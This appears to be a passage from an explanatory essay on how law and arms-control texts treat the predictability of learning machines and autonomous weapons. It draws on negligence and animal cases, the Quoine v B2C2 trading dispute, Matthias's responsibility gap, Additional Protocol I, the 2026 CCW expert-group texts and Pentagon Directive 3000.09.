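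The comparison with dogs answers the first reply fairly well, since a handler learns what a dog will do without sharing its psychology. It does not answer the third, because dogs are not copies of one another, so if one handler's dog goes wrong, his neighbour's is probably fine. Copies do have one advantage for Wood's proposal, because a handler who knows one drone knows something about every drone with the same software. But an update could suddenly make what handlers across the army have learned out of date.

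A handler also needs a warning and enough time to act on it. Wood can leash his dog in time because its sniffing changes before it finds the food. A network may give no outward sign before it mistakes a radiator for a person, and the weapon it controls may fire a fraction of a second later. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons.

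Wood describes one of the worst failures of such a team. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He points out that opacity did not cause the disaster and that better communication between units could have prevented it. He offers this as a reason to put more effort into teams than into explanations, but the disaster also suggests that we should not depend on the team alone, since this crew was professional and its system was not opaque in principle.

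How well handlers can foresee what weapons that use machine learning will do is an empirical question, and outsiders have little evidence on it. Cummings (2026), in a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules that people wrote, although developers are working hard to add neural networks. She adds that militaries are unwilling to share performance issues. An army may know that its drones resemble system A, and know where they fail, while outsiders have to treat them as system B.

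## What law and weapons rules require to be foreseeable

Courts were deciding what people must foresee long before weapons contained software. Under the law of *negligence*, a person who carelessly causes harm has to compensate the victim only if a reasonable person could have foreseen that harm. But almost any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, so the result often depends on whether the defendant had to foresee the exact event or only that kind of event. In other areas of law, the question is how an animal or a program would respond to a given input.

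### A lamp and a bath of molten cyanide

One evening in November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea and left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with four red paraffin warning lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps and went in to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, there was an explosion, and the younger boy, Hughes, fell in and was severely burned.

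In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a child was burned when paraffin escaped from a lamp and turned to vapour, which the flame ignited. Anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, but the expert witnesses thought this sequence of events very unlikely. The Scottish courts rejected the claim. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reversed their decision. Lord Reid held that it was no defence that "a known source of danger" had caused the injury in an unforeseeable way.

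*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) had the opposite outcome. A factory worker accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at about 800 degrees Celsius. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Later experiments showed that the heat had caused a chemical change in the cover that released water, which turned to steam. Doughty's lawyers argued that the cover could foreseeably have splashed someone, and that the eruption was just another way for hot liquid to reach him. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Pearce, who had also been one of the judges in Hughes's case, thought it unrealistic to treat the eruption as a kind of splash.

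The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the "kind" of harm simply means the injury, since both victims suffered burns. The judges did not put it this way, but the people in the two cases also knew different things. If someone had warned the Post Office workers that a boy was about to drop a lit lamp down the manhole, they would have run to stop him. At the factory, nobody saw a reason to move away after the cover fell in, because they knew the input but were wrong about the response. The court excused this ignorance because no reasonable employer could have known better at the time, but an employer who had read about the later experiments could not have used that excuse.

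Judges can still disagree about how broadly to describe the kind of harm. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats. A 14-year-old boy and his friend jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on him and broke his back. The Court of Appeal thought the council need only have foreseen that rotten planks might give way under a child. The House of Lords decided for the boy because it thought the council should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. This is the problem of grain again, and neither court had a formula for deciding how broad the description should be.

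If the rescue drone flies past a man lying under a blanket, its manufacturer probably couldn't have foreseen that particular scan. A court that followed Hughes might well find this irrelevant, because anyone selling a rescue drone can foresee that it will sometimes miss a person. The manufacturer would have a better defence if the drone's battery reacted with a gas in the mine in a way that no chemist had observed.

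### Horses that bolt when frightened

English law on animals comes closer to requiring input-conditional prediction. In one case, three horses in a Devon field took fright at night, broke through the fence and ran to a main road, where one collided with a car and injured the driver, Mr Mirvahedy. Nobody found out what had frightened the horses, and their keepers, the Henleys, had not been careless about the fence.

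The Animals Act 1971 makes keepers pay for some harm their animals cause, even if the keepers took proper care. One provision covers dangerous characteristics that a species normally shows only "in particular circumstances", provided the keeper knew about them. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords decided by three to two that this provision covered the Henleys' horses, which had bolted. The Henleys could not have predicted that the horses would bolt that night, but they knew that horses may bolt when badly frightened. The two dissenting judges thought the provision did not cover behaviour that is normal for any horse in those circumstances.

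The Act refers to what the keeper actually knew, whereas judges in negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. If lawmakers copied that part of the Act for machines, a company could reduce its liability by never finding out how its drone behaves in smoke. Judging the company by what a reasonable manufacturer would have found out would remove the incentive to skip such tests.

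### A sale at 250 times the market price

On 19 April 2017, a trading program belonging to the company B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin on an exchange run by the Singapore company Quoine. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, but the program sold them for about 10 bitcoin each. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

The sale resulted from several programs reacting to one oversight. Quoine had changed some passwords without updating its own price-quoting program, which could no longer get data from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the orders on Quoine's exchange, but when it found too few, it offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written in. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who traded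 with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one party is mistaken about its terms and the other knows it. But only programs had taken part in the sale, and a program doesn't know anything in the relevant sense, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted.

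Four of the five judges examined the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen, at any time from writing the program to the sale, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. They concluded that he had no such knowledge. They also held that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, since the price was clear. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not make them trade at such a price.

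Lord Mance dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to trading by computers, and asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the sales. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong with the computer systems, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The judges treated B2C2's program as deterministic, so Boonen could predict that it would offer ether at 10 bitcoin if there were too few orders, but not that Quoine would forget to update its own program. The majority asked about something between these two predictions, which was what he believed about the circumstances in which somebody would accept the offer. Lord Mance's question required no prediction, because his reasonable trader already knows what happened.

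The majority's approach works well for a program whose author chose the fallback price. It would be harder to apply to a program that had learned its prices from data, because there might be no moment when anyone decided to offer ether at 10 bitcoin. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, said that the law would probably have to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's approach would apply unchanged to a learned program. Its drawback is that a trader who made an unusually good deal would not know whether a court would later cancel it.

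### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*, that machines that learn would leave nobody to answer for what they do. Traditionally, we blame the operator if she uses a machine against its instructions, and the manufacturer if it doesn't work as the instructions say. But a manufacturer can't write down how a machine will behave if that depends on what the machine goes on to learn. Matthias concluded that nobody has "enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. The main steps of his argument are:

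1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a machine will do if it goes on learning in use.
4. So there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible for what such a machine does.

If "predict" means predict unconditionally, step 3 is true of any learning machine in surroundings nobody can foresee, but step 2 is false. A thermostat's owner has all the control she needs without such a prediction, and it is fair to hold her responsible if she sets the dial to 35 degrees and makes her guests ill.

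Step 2 is more plausible if "predict" means saying what the machine would do given particular inputs. Someone who has no idea how a machine would respond to any input does not control it. On this input-conditional reading, however, step 3 is false of some learning machines. The drone that raises its dust limit by 5 after each mistake learns in use, but an operator with its flight records can predict its turns. The argument works only if "predict" means the same thing in both steps, and Matthias needs the input-conditional reading to make step 2 believable.

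The argument still holds for a narrower class of machines. Suppose a drone retrains its network during a long flight, out of contact with its operators, and nobody has set limits on what it can learn. It may then be impossible to predict how the drone would respond to a person in its path.

Even so, an operator chose to send the drone. If she knew that it might change in ways she couldn't foresee, and that there were people in the tunnels, she could foresee the kind of harm that might follow, which would probably have been enough for the judges in Hughes's case. Matthias could reply that she is responsible for taking a risk, but not for the particular death. That is a fair point, because if two operators take the same risk and only one drone kills someone, it isn't obvious that one operator deserves more blame than the other. But the dead man's family would still have someone to hold to account.

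Someone can also owe compensation without deserving blame, as the Henleys did. A legislature could make the owners of learning machines pay for the harm the machines cause, because the owners profit from them and can buy insurance. Victims would then be compensated, even though nobody would be to blame. This also happens in accidents that don't involve learning machines, such as the eruption that burned Doughty.

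Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He held that armies can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths they cause, and that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. The laws of war already place duties on the commander, including some about what she must foresee.

### Attacks whose effects nobody can limit

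The main rule, in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids *indiscriminate* attacks, which are liable to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't aim it at a specific military target, uses a weapon that can't be aimed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects can't be limited as the Protocol requires. For example, an attacker may target a barracks with an infectious disease but can't keep the disease from reaching the nearby town.

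The Protocol also forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule depends on what the attacker forecasts, before the attack, that its effects will be, but an unreasonable forecast doesn't excuse him. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available to him, could have expected.

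A commander can meet this standard without knowing exactly what her weapon will hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The targets she should expect it to strike depend on what is in the area and how the weapon responds to it.

Suppose she wants to release a swarm of anti-tank weapons over farmland, and that they will come across every vehicle there. By day there are 40 cars and 2 bulldozers. Tests suggest that the weapons attack one car in 1,000 and nine bulldozers in ten. The number of civilian vehicles she should expect them to attack is

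40 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.84.

At night there are 10 cars and no bulldozers, and the number falls to 0.01. She has made the attack far safer, even though she knows no more about the weapons than before. But if the tests were misleading and the weapons attack one car in ten, the number at night is 1, a hundred times higher than she thought. The error would make no difference if there were no cars or bulldozers.

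The Protocol therefore doesn't require input-conditional predictability in so many words, but a commander often can't forecast the effects without it.

### The ICRC's proposal and its critics

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states adopt new rules for autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted and explained". For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present.

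Here again, the effects must be predictable. The words "designed or used" mean that a weapon's legality can depend on where it is used, so an anti-tank weapon might be lawful in an empty desert but prohibited beside a building site. The wording does not specify who must predict the effects. An engineer with the test data and a copy of the software may be able to predict effects that a lieutenant in the field cannot.

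The line between predictable and unpredictable weapons is also hard to draw. Any weapon's effects are predictable to some people, for some inputs, at some level of detail. One government could call a weapon predictable because its engineers correctly predict 99 attacks in 100, and another could call it unpredictable because nobody can explain the remaining attack. The word "sufficiently" does not settle which government is right. The ICRC could answer that the laws of war already contain such words, since commanders have to judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive", which has no numerical definition either.

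Another problem is that the proposal, read literally, would prohibit a weapon if its effects failed any one of the tests set by the three verbs. That might rule out a weapon that its handlers can predict well but nobody can explain, which Wood would allow.

In 2024, Alexander Blanchard, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed regulating autonomous weapons by risk instead. They adapted a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Assessors would judge how likely and how severe a harmful event would be, then place the weapon in a table that combines the two. States and other interested parties would decide together how much risk to tolerate.

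Their risk-based approach is better in one respect, because it takes account of what could go wrong. But it still requires a line between tolerable and intolerable risk, and governments may disagree about that line just as much. Someone must also estimate how likely the harm is, and the armies that want to use the weapons usually have the best data. A prohibition could put the burden of proof on those armies by forbidding them to use a weapon until they can show what its effects would be. A risk-based rule could do the same by treating an unknown likelihood of harm as high.

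### What the states agreed in Geneva

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had meanwhile set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft for a possible international instrument. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited using such weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the laws of war require in the circumstances of use. Unlike the ICRC's proposal, it also specified who should be able to anticipate the effects. States should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control them, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

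Under another paragraph, which came close to Wood's standard, states should use tests, realistic simulations and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations and its "anticipated effects in different circumstances". Anticipating those effects is a conditional prediction, but it predicts effects from situations rather than actions from inputs.

Under the December text, a weapon should also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a weapon from enlarging its own search area, but it's less clear that it would stop a weapon from changing what it recognises as a tank. A weapon with the parameter "attack only tanks" could learn to classify tractors as tanks without changing that parameter.

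An earlier version from 2025 had also asked for systems that are "adequately predictable". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The language returned in a July 2026 draft. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that draft required a weapon's "identification, selection and engagement functions" to be adequately predictable and reliable. These functions are how the weapon responds to what its sensors detect, so the requirement covered responses to inputs, in addition to the draft's separate requirement about effects. The ICRC argued that the two requirements together put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

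The requirement was missing again from the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

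How much the states lost depends on what remains. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarizing the report at the same meeting. He said that measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects "in different circumstances". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had argued in March that adequately understanding a system's effects also depends on its predictability and reliability. That is true only where the weapon could attack the wrong thing, such as a car or a tractor. In most places where armies fight, then, a commander still needs to know how her weapon responds to its inputs to meet the remaining requirement. But the deleted words would have given reviewers something to test before the weapon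 left the factory.

The states also disagree about whether the text adds anything to existing law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate put a reservation on record a few hours before the adoption. He said that the paragraphs containing the word "must" only reflect obligations that each state already has, including paragraph 32, which in the July draft prohibited weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. He added that Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, did not accept these paragraphs as settled rules that bind every state.

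The Convention's review conference met in November to decide what to do with the report. It ended on the 21st with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will continue for two years and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can still block a treaty when the two years end.

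The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It contrasted them with a bullet, whose trajectory is distinct and predictable. A rifle shot also differs in timing, because the soldier has usually chosen the target a second before firing, which leaves little time for the situation to change.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone can exercise judgment about a weapon she can't predict, for example by deciding not to use it, so this requirement doesn't make predictability mandatory.

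Under the testing requirements, developers have to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This concerns how the weapon responds to its inputs, including those an enemy has chosen to fool it. The requirements also limit the results of using the weapon. It must complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions.

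Under the directive, engineers and testers have to anticipate how the weapon will function, and the operator's intentions determine which attacks count as mistakes. The directive defines an *unintended engagement* partly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. If an operator releases a weapon over farmland to attack any tanks it finds, an attack on a bulldozer is unintended, but an attack on a tank is not, even if she did not know that the tank existed.

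The directive requires testing in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or a loss of control, so a weapon that could do more damage must undergo more demanding tests. To that extent, the department already regulates by risk. The directive does not set a threshold for how accurate the predictions must be. The 2023 version also requires the use of AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The list does not include "predictable", but "governable" partly makes up for the omission because it includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

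The directive is department policy rather than a law or a treaty, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other countries. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Even then, lawyers must review the weapon.
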